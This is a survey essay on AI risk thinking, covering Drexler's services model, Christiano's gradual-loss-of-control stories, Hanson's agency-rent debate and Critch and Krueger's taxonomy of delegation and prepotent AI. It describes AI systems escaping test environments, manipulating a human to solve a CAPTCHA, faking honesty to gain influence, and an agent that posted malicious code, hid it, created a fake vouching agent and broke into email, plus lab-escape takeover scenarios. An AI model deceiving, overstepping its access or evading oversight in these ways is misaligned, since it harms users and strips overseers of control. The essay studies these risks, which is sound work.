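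A system that only gives advice could still manipulate its client. Let *p* be the chance that the client follows the advice and *v* the value of the result if they do. If developers reward the system for *pv*, it can raise its reward by exaggerating. With *v* at 10, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the reward from 5 to 9. Rewarding the system for *v* alone removes this incentive. Drexler preferred the second method but feared that it might lose in the market, because customers may choose the adviser that appeals to them most, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false.

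### Who directs the services

Drexler thought his model made the choices of AI systems easier to deal with, but left the harder question of how people might choose to use them. He expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority. Missile defence and rapid trading may be too fast for humans, but people have time to think about long-term strategy. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options and let a person choose. This gives people real control only if they understand the options well enough to tell them apart.

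The people in charge may also be in conflict. Drexler warned that services could help people who want to do harm, and that even without ill will, "one person's service may be another person's threat". A service that saves an employer money may put someone else out of work. The employer and the worker may both have legitimate interests, and Drexler described the resulting questions as political, legal and economic.

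To address violent conflict, he proposed security services that would protect everyone impartially. Before any dangerous agent existed, AI systems would play attackers and defenders in simulations, with the defenders given far greater resources. Governments or others could then deploy the defences that worked, along with enough surveillance to limit what any hostile group or AI could physically do. He acknowledged that this raised deep questions about law and constitutional order, including how powerful rivals would come to accept the arrangement, and that he could not explore them in the report. A system able to restrain every attacker would also have much of the power that Bostrom attributed to a singleton, so who controlled it would matter a great deal.

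Drexler was more sceptical of a plan for one very powerful AI to take control of the world and run it according to human values. He thought it impossible to define those values in a way that people would generally accept, or to build a system they would trust with the job. Other powers might also attack the project before it could succeed.

His model doesn't predict how many organisations will own the services. AI research was spread across many groups when he wrote, and he thought it could stay that way. But if research accelerated and the best tools were private, one group might pull far ahead. A single company could then own thousands of separate services, and it could misuse all of them even if the checks between services stopped any AI from deceiving it.

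### Why agents might win anyway

Drexler's services resemble what other writers call tool AI. In the strict version, the AI only supplies information, and humans approve and carry out every action. Three years before Drexler's report, Gwern (2016) argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such tools would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents, which act on their own and can learn how to learn better. Gwern held that all problems are really reinforcement learning problems, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring.

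Much of this is compatible with Drexler's model, because his collection of services includes agents. A self-driving car makes each turn without its passenger's approval, but it drives only to the place the passenger has chosen. Developers can also train a system by trial and error and then release a version that no longer learns.

Gwern's argument is harder to answer for jobs whose steps nobody can list in advance. Suppose the roofer wants to hand over his whole business for a year. An agent that remembers every customer, supplier and mistake might do better than a dozen services that each see part of the work. A coordinating service could keep all the records and assign the tasks, but it would look much like a general agent.

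*Tools want to become agents*, a short blog post, describes how a tool AI might recommend that it be made an agent. Its controller asks for the best plan to reach some goal with the money, energy and influence available. The AI is also one of the controller's resources, perhaps the most powerful one, so the best plan may be to let it act on its own. A bounded request can therefore produce an unbounded plan. Under Drexler's model, other services would criticise the plan and a person could reject it, but someone who keeps rejecting the most profitable plans may lose business to a competitor who accepts them.

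Another objection is that the collection might behave as one agent even if every service keeps to its task. Drexler answered that a group of rational agents need not maximise any single utility function. For example, suppose three services rank three plans and decide by majority vote:

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

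Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores for the plans can match these results, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

The example shows that a collection can lack a single goal, but many collections could still have one. A company can pursue profit for decades even though the people in it have limited jobs. If a client told a coordinating service to make as much money as possible, the service could split the work into thousands of bounded tasks, and the whole collection would be serving an unbounded goal.

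Drexler conceded much of this. He wrote that services could combine to form a complete general agent, that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that dangerous behaviour might emerge from interactions between services without anyone intending it. He thought people would probably build general agents unless someone stopped them, and that advanced services would make such agents easier to build. He hoped that by then the world would already have powerful services for defence and for research on controlling these agents.

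### The model after large language models

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI described GPT-2, an early large language model. Such models learn to predict text, and a single model can then translate, write code and answer medical questions, jobs that Drexler had expected separate systems to do. Reviewing the report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, he thought its general picture still fitted well, even though the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated. Developers were adapting general models to particular tasks with extra training and instructions, and he concluded that general ability makes specialised services easier to build.

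Some of his predictions had held up well. AI systems were helping to improve other AI systems by giving them training data and feedback, without any system rewriting itself. Language models had also learned a lot about what people approve of, largely from text written by people.

He did accept that language models had significantly weakened the report's argument that putting every ability into one agent would be needlessly complicated. General agents seemed easier to build than he had thought. He still knew of no persuasive reason to prefer them, but expected people to build them anyway. He also noted that a language model with no goals of its own could play the part of an AI planning to conquer the world if someone prompted it to. He expected the greatest threat to come from people who used AI irresponsibly, maliciously or to gain power.

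The post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his assurance that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated". It adds that anyone who can build aligned AI, from tools or otherwise, could probably use the same methods to build misaligned agents. The post doesn't treat this as a reason to stop working on tools, because the danger seems to exist whatever approach researchers take.

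Companies have since begun selling general agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that AI labs are trying to build agents because users want them and they make business sense. This counts heavily against Drexler's claim that general agents offer no compelling value, at least as a forecast of what companies would build and customers would buy.

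His picture of bounded tasks has held up better. When Maria asks OpenAI's Operator for groceries, the task ends once the order is placed. But the same agent can book her flights, and through its browser it can reach a large part of the internet. A program that can only estimate roof repairs has limits built in, while the limits on what Operator does come mainly from Maria's request and OpenAI's safeguards.

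A bounded task also doesn't guarantee bounded methods. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and how another OpenAI model thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Both models found steps that their tasks did not obviously call for, though neither case shows that a model had long-term aims. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to happen more often as developers train AI on harder problems. Drexler expected strong training to make systems keep more closely to their tasks if it penalised side effects. Two incidents can't settle which tendency is stronger, but they show that developers need to restrict what a system can access as well as what they ask it to do.

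General models also weaken the argument from separation. A company can instruct one copy of a model to propose a plan, another to criticise it and a third to monitor the result. Whether these count as one system or three depends on how systems are counted, but they have the same training and may miss the same dangers, like the ten identical critics. Drexler thought in 2023 that developers could make models differ through further training and different prompts. But a new prompt may change what a critic looks for without removing its blind spots. Experiments on groups of AI agents can help show how independent such copies are. Buying the planner and the critic from different companies may provide more of the separation Drexler had in mind, provided the companies didn't train their models in much the same way.

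## The 2019 stories of gradual loss of control

Drexler hoped that separate AI services would act as checks on one another. Two months after Drexler's report, Christiano's post *What failure looks like* (March 2019) described a world that has many separate, useful AI systems and still loses control of them. Christiano thought things would probably go wrong less dramatically than in the familiar catastrophe he opens with, in which one malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everybody else. His story has two parts, and both assume that nobody has worked out how to make AI systems try to do what their operators want.

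### Getting what we can measure

Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between these goals and ones that are hard to measure, because it can try enormous numbers of strategies and keep whatever scores best. For example, if you want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try a hundred approaches and keep the one that works. Trial and error is little use for helping him decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because you can't quickly find out whether you helped. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

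Suppose a police force tells an AI to reduce reported crime and gives it 100 hours of staff time a week. An hour of patrolling prevents one burglary, so reports fall by one. An hour spent making the complaint form longer prevents no burglaries, but it puts two people off reporting. An AI that tries only to reduce reports will spend all 100 hours on the form. Reports will fall by 200, but no burglaries will be prevented.

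Christiano expected people to catch such tricks for a while, perhaps by surveying victims as well as counting reports. Eventually, finding and fixing bad measures would become too hard for human reasoning, so people would hand that job to trained systems, which would also pursue something measurable. Attempts at reform would then run into the "collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". He still expected this kind of dependence in October 2026, when he predicted that humans would soon find much of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI to review other AI, according to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

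Life in this world looks good for quite some time. People really do get richer, and experts have reasonable arguments about whether anything is wrong. Companies make more and more of their profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors try to use their profits to change the world, and their advisers mislead them into thinking they have succeeded. A few countries slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a day when everyone agrees that humans have lost control. In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano compared humanity to a very rich person who gives subordinates instructions that never have any effect, and who can't work out whom to hold responsible.

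*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this part of the story is likely enough to worry about. As a reason for doubt, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that life has kept improving since the Industrial Revolution, even as people have relied on more and more measures and pursued them harder. That record is reassuring as long as people can still correct a bad measure once they notice it. In Christiano's story they lose that ability, and the record can't show how likely that is.

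### Systems that seek influence

The second part is about AI systems that act to increase their own power, as corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies do. Training tries out a vast number of programs and keeps those that score well. A program that seeks influence and understands its situation will score well too, because it has to score well to be used. The score therefore can't distinguish it from a program that is only trying to do the job.

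Christiano did not know how often training would produce such programs. He found it very plausible that it would do so by default, because many different goals would lead a program to seek influence and few of them are close to what the developers intended. But training changes a program gradually, so the program might learn roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to fake having it.

A small advantage could be enough for influence-seekers to take over. Suppose they start with 1% of all AI systems' influence, and the ratio of their influence to that of the other systems grows 10% each time companies update their systems. After 50 updates they would have about 54% of the total, and after 100 they would have more than 99%.

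People would try to stop this, but Christiano thought they could succeed only while they or their tools knew something the influence-seekers did not. If owners give more power to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain power. Once AI is more sophisticated than humans, the job of inspecting it must be automated too, and the systems that do it may also seek influence. This is a problem for Drexler's plan to use many independent critics, because the plan depends on training being able to produce honest ones.

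At first the influence-seekers behave well, because that gains them influence. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs, or a police system starts seizing resources when someone tries to shut it down. If people are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning. Eventually people depend on the systems so heavily that they could not recover from many failing together, which Christiano called a "correlated automation failure". From then on, an influence-seeker may gain more from such a failure than from behaving well. A war or a cyberattack makes a few systems misbehave, the disruption puts others in conditions they never met in training, and they fail too. Afterwards, people can't get rid of the influence-seekers. Christiano also described a quieter ending, in which generals give an order and find that nobody carries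 it out.

| | Who delegates | To how many systems | When people lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | Companies, investors, police forces and legislatures | Millions | When they can no longer correct bad measures without relying on trained systems |
| Second part | The same kinds of institutions, and armies | Many, of which an unknown share seek influence | When they could no longer recover from many failures at once, which may be long before the crash |

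The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo doubted that the crash would follow, because the most influential systems would also have the most to lose and might police one another. He pointed out that the world's leaders could in theory all launch coups at the same time, but that this is unlikely because they cannot commit to such a plan. Wei Dai replied that a collapse like this needs little planning, citing the many Chinese commanders who became warlords in the same period in the early twentieth century. He thought today's leaders hold back mainly because a coup would get them little that they don't already have. Ngo answered that coordination looks difficult if each system has about as much power as a company, and fairly easy if each has as much as a country. If he is right, a world with many small systems is safer from this kind of crash than one with a few large ones.

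### Harm without a culprit

A month before Christiano's post, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticised dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents because both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. They wanted people to look further back, at the pressures that made a bad outcome likely.

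Their example was the European railway network of 1914. Its interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. According to a well-known account that historians still debate, this helped cause the First World War and make it so large. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them.

AI might have a similar effect on nuclear weapons. If one country could use AI to analyse data and find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate. It might then escalate early in a crisis to avoid this, even if both countries only wanted to defend themselves and neither used AI weapons.

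Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked how the risk would change if one person behaved differently. In many cases of misuse, stopping one malicious person would prevent the harm, and in many accidents, making one engineer more careful would. But in many other situations, the risk would stay much the same whatever any one person did. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

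They also applied this approach to a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better engineering might have helped, but so would less pressure on them. The case involved one company and one car, so this kind of explanation does not require many AI systems.

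The railways and the missile-finding AI do what their owners want, while Christiano's systems don't, so the remedies differ. The remedy for the problem Christiano describes is AI that is better aligned with its users. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for shared rules and institutions, and cited the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rivals can sometimes agree on them.

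### Many users and systems, or one failure repeated?

Christiano's story can look like one about many users and many AI systems, though it doesn't use that label. The users are companies, investors and governments, and the systems number in the millions. People don't give up control in any single decision, and a country that slows down loses ground to the others. The researcher Sam Clarke wrote a short summary to make the story easier to pass on, and it opens with the words "Many agentic AI systems". Christiano told Filan that the situation would be like having ten bad employees for every human. He also said that people might find it hard to stop delegating to AI because nothing else would be as efficient, and because opting out could be "a very hard coordination problem".

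But every one of those employees is already failing its employer. Suppose Maria lets one AI manage her savings and trains it to make the total on her monthly statement as large as possible. It buys things that it can list at a high price but that nobody would pay for, so the total grows but she can't afford a new boiler. This is the failure from the first part of Christiano's story, with one user and one system. The failure from the second part can also begin in one system, because a single training run can produce a program that seeks influence.

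Christiano wrote that the concern about influence-seeking exists whether the reasoning happens "within a single computer" or across a whole economy of interacting agents. He also wrote that if AI improved fast enough, the same basic problems would occur inside one AI lab. In the comments, Dai suggested that AI-run companies might merge until a single AI controlled a country's economy and then overpowered humanity. Christiano replied that this would make the risks worse without changing the broad outline of his story.

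One way to weigh the two readings is to keep the millions of systems but suppose that each sincerely tries to help its user. Most of the story would then disappear, because the investors' AI advisers would tell them that their money was achieving nothing, and the police force's AI would admit that crime had not fallen. Dai listed several dangers that would remain, such as groups of people settling space and building terrible utopias with the help of loyal AIs. Christiano classed these as different problems from the one he was describing. In 2021, he and Critch debated whether aligned systems could still do great harm together, and work on "gradual disempowerment" returned to this question in 2025.

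If the story has only one user and one misaligned AI system, the failure still occurs, but Maria can correct it. When she finds she can't spend her savings, she can dismiss the AI adviser and hire a human. But if every AI adviser has the same fault, and people without one earn much less, she has no better option. Christiano told Filan that people might also be unable to reverse course because, with 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI systems of human ability, the systems could stop them.

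His text therefore fits the second reading better. AI systems fail their own users in a great many places. The number of users and systems mostly explains why people can't undo the damage. The main exception is the chain of failures in the second part, which requires several systems that depend on each other.

Separate failures of this kind could also end in a world with many powers. Shulman imagined that the United States and China might each fall to their own AI systems while Japan's stayed loyal, leaving some states run by humans and others by AI. He also persuaded Christiano to be clearer about force. Some readers had taken "influence" to mean persuasion, but Christiano said it included control of the military, and that robot armies were an important aspect of the second part. He did not expect them to be an early concern in the first part, because he thought developers could probably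 train AI to avoid obvious violence even if they failed to give it the right goals.

### Do smarter agents cheat their employers more?

Hanson read Christiano's story as a claim about agents and employers. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (April 2019), he argued that Christiano's fear did not fit what economists know about delegation. He had made a similar objection to Yudkowsky in 2008, saying that a sudden takeover by one AI did not fit what they know about growth.

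Economists call the extra income an agent can get because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does an "agency rent". If a roofer finishes a job in two days and Maria, who can't see the roof, pays him for three, the third day's pay is an agency rent. Hanson thought that what principals lose this way probably grows in proportion to the value of the work, so if Maria has twice as much done, her gains and her losses to agents both about double. Christiano's argument, as Hanson understood it, required the losses to grow so much faster than the gains that AI would leave people far worse off than before. Hanson knew of no research that supported this.

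Economists have found that delegation is harder when agents can hide information, when results are noisy, when agents are unique, and when agents can easily coordinate. According to Hanson, they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else being equal. The usual models assume that agents reason perfectly, and the losses from delegation are still modest. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would be worse off with more capable ones. He argued that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to show why.

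Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in February 2020, after consulting several economists. They asked Christiano whether his story required enormous agency rents, and he said it did not. He compared the rise of AI to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 and AI systems keep a tenth of it as rents. Humans then have 900, nine times as much as before, but the AI systems have as much as all of humanity had before. If the AI systems save their rents while humans spend, their share of the wealth will grow. Christiano worried about what they might eventually do with that wealth.

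Carlier and Davidson concluded that the research neither contradicts Christiano nor provides much evidence on whether he is right. It can help estimate how much an agent will gain, but not how the agent will use those gains. If an employee buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer, economists would not count the employer's loss as an agency rent.

Carlier and Davidson also found that principal-agent research seldom covers the situation Christiano had in mind, in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. After a long search, they knew of only two papers that did. Results often depend on small details of a model, and most models assume that courts will enforce any contract. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong had objected that courts might not be able to enforce contracts against advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson replied that people would soon notice this and stop using AI,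 but one reader doubted that people would notice so soon. In the first part of Christiano's story, people lose the ability to notice such problems.

Carlier and Davidson suggested that the history of military security might be more relevant, since guards and protectors have killed the rulers they served. Edward V of England was a real counterpart to Hanson's young monarch. He became king at twelve, in April 1483, and by July his capable uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, had taken the throne. The case shows why it matters whether anyone can punish clever advisers, though one case doesn't show that they are usually dangerous.

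Hanson answered that he had never said the research refuted Christiano, only that those who thought AI was a special case bore the burden of argument. He added that people can complain about simplified assumptions in any theory. That is true, but a model that leaves out a danger can't show that the danger is small.

The dispute also bears on whether many AI systems are safer than one. Carlier and Davidson noted that AI is easy to copy, so competition between systems might keep their rents low, just as a customer can pick the most trustworthy of several roofers. Dai asked why any rents would survive it, and Carlier and Davidson changed their wording to say only that AI agents could get some. Competition would not give this protection if the systems worked together, and Hanson had listed such cooperation among the things that make delegation harder.

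Researchers have since begun to test actual AI agents. A comment below Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, in which agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. They also criticised the usual picture of one designer and one AI, since in practice many people and systems with different values interact. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the economists' approach to cases where one language model delegates to another, and applies it to models that secretly pursue goals of their own. This work bears on whether AI agents act against their principals, but it can't yet show whether the gains would add up to the kind of power Christiano feared.

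### Christiano's view in November 2026

In 2021, Christiano told Filan that AI had a 5 to 10% chance of being able to take over most human jobs within ten years. He also guessed that the risk of failing to align AI made the future 10 or 20% worse on average. He is now much more worried about the near future. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" by late 2029 and meaningful risks even in the following six to twelve months (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia).

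By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and even an American president could no more stop them than you or I could stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, also quotes his estimate that the risk over three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. These numbers are his personal judgement. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

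Part of his reasoning is familiar from 2019. Training rewards AI for high scores rather than for really helping people, and the systems are learning to game the grading. His example in Toronto came from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. It also broke into the maintainer's email. The agent did this for one assigned task, without pressure from a competitor. The incident shows that an AI can deceive people to get a result, but not that it wanted influence for its own sake.

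The setting of the story has changed more. In 2019 Christiano pictured AI spread across the whole economy, but his main worry for the very short term is now that AI research will be automated inside the labs. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises a scenario from the interview in which a group of rogue agents gains control of the company that built it and escapes. Billions of copies then take over the internet and overthrow the US government. This is close to Christiano's 2019 account of fast progress, in which the same problems arise inside one lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the scenario remarkably close to one he might have given in 2016, except for the timing.

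Only one company has to lose control for this scenario to begin, but competition from its rivals makes the scenario harder to prevent. Christiano told Patel that the labs' security is too weak to stop thieves from taking their models or methods. A company that slowed down for safety might see a foreign competitor steal its work and race ahead. He wants the labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thought could take six to twelve months. He admitted that few people share his view.

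## The 2020 taxonomy of stakeholders and AI systems

Christiano thought people could lose control of AI across a whole economy or inside a single company. These cases differ in how many people give the orders and how many AI systems carry them out. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger proposed sorting cases by both numbers. Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in preventing human extinction and wanted to start on the technical problems.

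"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" focuses on extinction because people can agree fairly easily on what extinction is and that it would be bad, but disagree about what would benefit humanity. The paper does not try to show that AI would probably cause extinction.

### Four kinds of delegation

The classification puts the number of human stakeholders first and the number of AI systems second.

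| Kind of delegation | Stakeholders | AI systems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One | One | Maria tells her assistant to order groceries |
| Single/multi | One | Several | A delivery company runs a fleet of self-driving vans |
| Multi/single | Several | One | Three countries share a system that divides electricity among them |
| Multi/multi | Several | Several | Two self-driving cars with different passengers meet at a junction |

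A stakeholder here is someone who delegates, so the passengers are stakeholders but a pedestrian is not, even though the cars could hit her. Elsewhere, Critch and Krueger use the word more loosely for anyone with an interest in what an AI system does.

An institution counts as one stakeholder if it is unified enough for an AI system to model it as one person. A company whose managers agree on what they want would usually qualify, but a coalition government whose ministries send contradictory orders would not. Critch and Krueger left open exactly how unified an institution must be, so two people could put the same case in different cells of the taxonomy.

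In the 2020 taxonomy, AI systems count as separate if they are "operationally separated", meaning that each has fast connections among its own sensors, processors and moving parts but only slow connections to the others. Suppose each delivery van in a fleet sends a gigabyte of camera data a second to its own computer and a few kilobytes a second to the other vans. Each van is then a separate system. If one central computer received all the camera data and steered every van, the fleet would be closer to a single system.

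Critch and Krueger set no threshold for counting machines as one system or many, and accepted that viewing the same machines both ways can be useful. But they warned that treating a fleet as one agent hides some hard problems, such as how to divide the work and how much autonomy each van should have.

By this rule, copies of one language model that plan, criticise and monitor a project are three systems if they run separately and exchange only short messages. The number of systems depends on the connections between them, not on how similar they are.

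### Comprehension, instruction and control

Critch and Krueger thought people need three abilities to delegate successfully. Comprehension is understanding how an AI system works and what it will do. Instruction is telling it what to do. Control is keeping or regaining command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed.

Critch and Krueger compare delegating to an AI system to a chief executive, Alice, managing her employee Bob. Alice has to know roughly what Bob can do and explain what she wants in terms he will understand. If he starts behaving erratically, she can cancel his building pass or fire him. They class unplugging a machine as control, rather than as an instruction to stop, because it has to work even when the machine ignores every other command.

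Control becomes harder when there are many systems. A shutdown procedure that is safe for one AI system may be dangerous if every system in a network follows it at once, just as a hospital can manage if one doctor stays home ill but not if all of them do. Shutting down only some of the systems may also be dangerous, as it would be if pilots kept taking off while the air traffic controllers were on strike.

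Stakeholders who share a system have to decide who may shut it down. Critch and Krueger suggest requiring everyone's agreement for some systems and letting any stakeholder act alone for others. If ten countries share a system, each with a 1% chance of ordering an unnecessary shutdown each year, and any of them can act alone, the chance of at least one such shutdown is about 10% a year. If all ten must agree, such mistakes almost disappear, but one country can keep a dangerous system running. A country that can shut down a system everyone depends on can also threaten to do so. Critch and Krueger take this as an argument against building systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

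Multi/multi delegation adds problems of privacy and interference. A company may need to know whether a rival's AI is safe without learning the rival's secrets. An AI assistant should carry out its user's orders without ruining other people's plans. Anyone who reprograms their own AI system may make it dangerous to everyone else.

### Why one stakeholder and one system may not last

Most technical research on AI safety before 2020 concerned single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger thought this emphasis could be misleading because success with single/single delegation would create pressure towards multi/multi delegation. According to their multiplicity thesis, once one stakeholder can delegate effectively to a powerful AI system, there will probably soon be incentives for others to share control of it, for someone to reproduce its abilities, or both.

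For example, suppose three founders run a laboratory and build an AI that is far better than any human chemist. The number of stakeholders or systems could then grow in four ways:

- **Outsiders seek control.** The government fears new poisons and the drug companies want new medicines, so both demand a say in what the AI does.
- **The creators fall out.** The founders never settled what to do if they succeeded. One now wants to sell the AI's discoveries and another wants to give them away, so the laboratory no longer acts as one stakeholder.
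- **The laboratory sells copies.** Hospitals and chemical companies will pay well for an AI of their own.
- **Rivals replicate it.** Other laboratories have seen that such an AI is possible, and have scientific and commercial reasons to build one.

Fights over control lead to multi/single delegation. Sales and imitation lead to multi/multi delegation, because each buyer or rival directs its own system.

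The thesis is about incentives, so it could be true even if the number of systems never grew. For example, the founders might refuse to sell, or a government might seize the laboratory and forbid anyone to copy its work. Critch and Krueger also don't estimate how long they mean by "soon". But their argument shows that someone would have to act to keep the numbers at one.

For the same reason, progress on single/single delegation could cause harm. If researchers discovered how to make an assistant serve one customer perfectly, ten companies might start selling such assistants. The discovery would help researchers who study groups of AI systems, but the sales would put millions of people into a multi/multi situation before those researchers had finished. Critch and Krueger therefore distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. They add that companies confident of controlling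 their own AI might be more willing to race to release it.

### Whether to prepare in advance

An optimistic view is that future people will be able to deal with many stakeholders and systems by ordinary means, such as treaties and technical standards. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of CFCs. Countries signed it only 14 years after scientists discovered, in 1973, that these gases damage the ozone layer. Engineers also agreed on the basic rules of the internet through an organisation with no formal hierarchy.

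On a pessimistic view, people will struggle to coordinate unless researchers have prepared technical solutions. The flash crash of 2010 is one warning, because AI could let programs interact in far more areas than share trading. Critch and Krueger also mention the First World War, when armies had machine guns and mustard gas but had not adapted their tactics to them.

They ask us to imagine that, ten years from now, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly. But if the fastest-growing industries were also the dirtiest, people could ruin the environment very quickly. There might also be many more attempts to seize power. Giving everyone a powerful AI assistant could have similar effects.

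Governments had years to respond to the damage from CFCs, while the flash crash took minutes. These examples suggest that treaties are more likely to be enough if harm from AI develops slowly, leaving people time to negotiate.

Critch and Krueger did not say which view was right, but they concluded that it would be wise to think about multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world becomes unstable and needs the answers. They wrote that pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent what it predicts. Their argument is a good reason to do some research early, because nobody would survive an extinction to learn from the mistake. It doesn't settle how to divide effort between multi/multi delegation and single/single delegation, which they considered the first and simplest problem to solve.

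### Prepotent AI

An AI might take control of the future from humans without being better than them at everything. Critch and Krueger call an AI prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through farming and industry, and if humans could not stop or reverse the change even if everyone agreed to try. CHAI, Critch's research centre, describes prepotence in its announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), as a weaker property than superintelligence and one that is likely to appear earlier.

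Several abilities might make AI prepotent. It might do science and engineering better than all the world's experts combined. It might copy itself and use up resources too fast for people to intervene. It might also manipulate nations into giving up control of what they own. Critch and Krueger compare the self-copying AI to a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent animal because it only has to get past the immune system.

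Critch and Krueger avoided building on the idea of superintelligence partly because Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seem to assume that it is close to a rational agent. Their own definition of an AI system covers any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or have the same makers. A million competing programs could therefore be prepotent together, even if people could easily switch off any one of them.

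Critch and Krueger thought that humans would probably not survive prepotent AI unless somebody worked to keep them alive. Humans need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. If humans need 20 conditions to survive, and a transformation of the Earth has an independent 5% chance of violating each, the chance that it violates at least one is about 64%.

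These numbers are an illustration, and Critch and Krueger admitted that nobody could calculate the risk from a real system. Real developers would presumably try to keep people alive, but nobody knows how hard they would have to try. Some nuclear power plants and air traffic controllers have avoided serious accidents for decades. But Charles Perrow, who studied industrial disasters, expected catastrophic failures wherever the parts of a dangerous system interact in complex and tightly connected ways. Critch and Krueger asked why anyone should take the risk when people could build very useful AI that is not prepotent.

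### Disasters that no single team causes

To classify the ways in which people might deploy a prepotent AI that humanity could not survive, Critch and Krueger ask a series of questions about its developers:

1. Was no single team mainly responsible for developing it? If so, this is uncoordinated development.
2. If one team was responsible, did it fail to recognise that the AI was, or would become, prepotent?
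3. If the team recognised this, did it wrongly believe that humans would survive?
4. If it knew the danger, did the AI go into use without its permission, for instance after a theft?
5. If not, the team allowed the deployment, perhaps out of indifference, malice or confusion.

In Critch and Krueger's example of uncoordinated development, Group A runs a powerful AI that manages an online service for developing machine-learning systems. The AI lacks one ability it would need to be prepotent. Group B then publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability. Group A's AI finds the algorithm, uses it and becomes prepotent. Each group built only part of the result, and nobody made sure that humans could survive the combination. Some members of both groups may have seen the danger, but each group had its own reasons to carry on. Critch and Krueger compare the groups to countries that keep emitting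 carbon because it suits their economies.

Only one AI system goes out of control in this example, although two groups contributed to it. The number of developers is therefore separate from the numbers of stakeholders and systems. For instance, one team could build an AI that serves a thousand customers.

Uncoordinated development could also happen gradually. In another scenario, people who want more efficient or transparent businesses set up companies run entirely by AI, perhaps starting in finance or manufacturing. These outcompete companies run by humans. Other AI companies take up mining, oil drilling and forestry, until AI companies can buy everything they need from each other. The machine economy can then grow without human workers or customers, and people can no longer influence it by refusing to trade.

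Critch and Krueger thought such an economy might be prepotent as a whole, even though nobody had decided to launch it. Its pollution or demand for resources could then make the Earth uninhabitable, unless the leading companies agreed to protect people who contributed nothing to their profits. Critch and Krueger did not discuss whether humans might live on shares in the companies, as Hanson expected them to in an economy of ems.

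### What the research directions cover

Critch and Krueger list 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of extinction. They sort these by the kind of delegation and by the ability that each would improve:

| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

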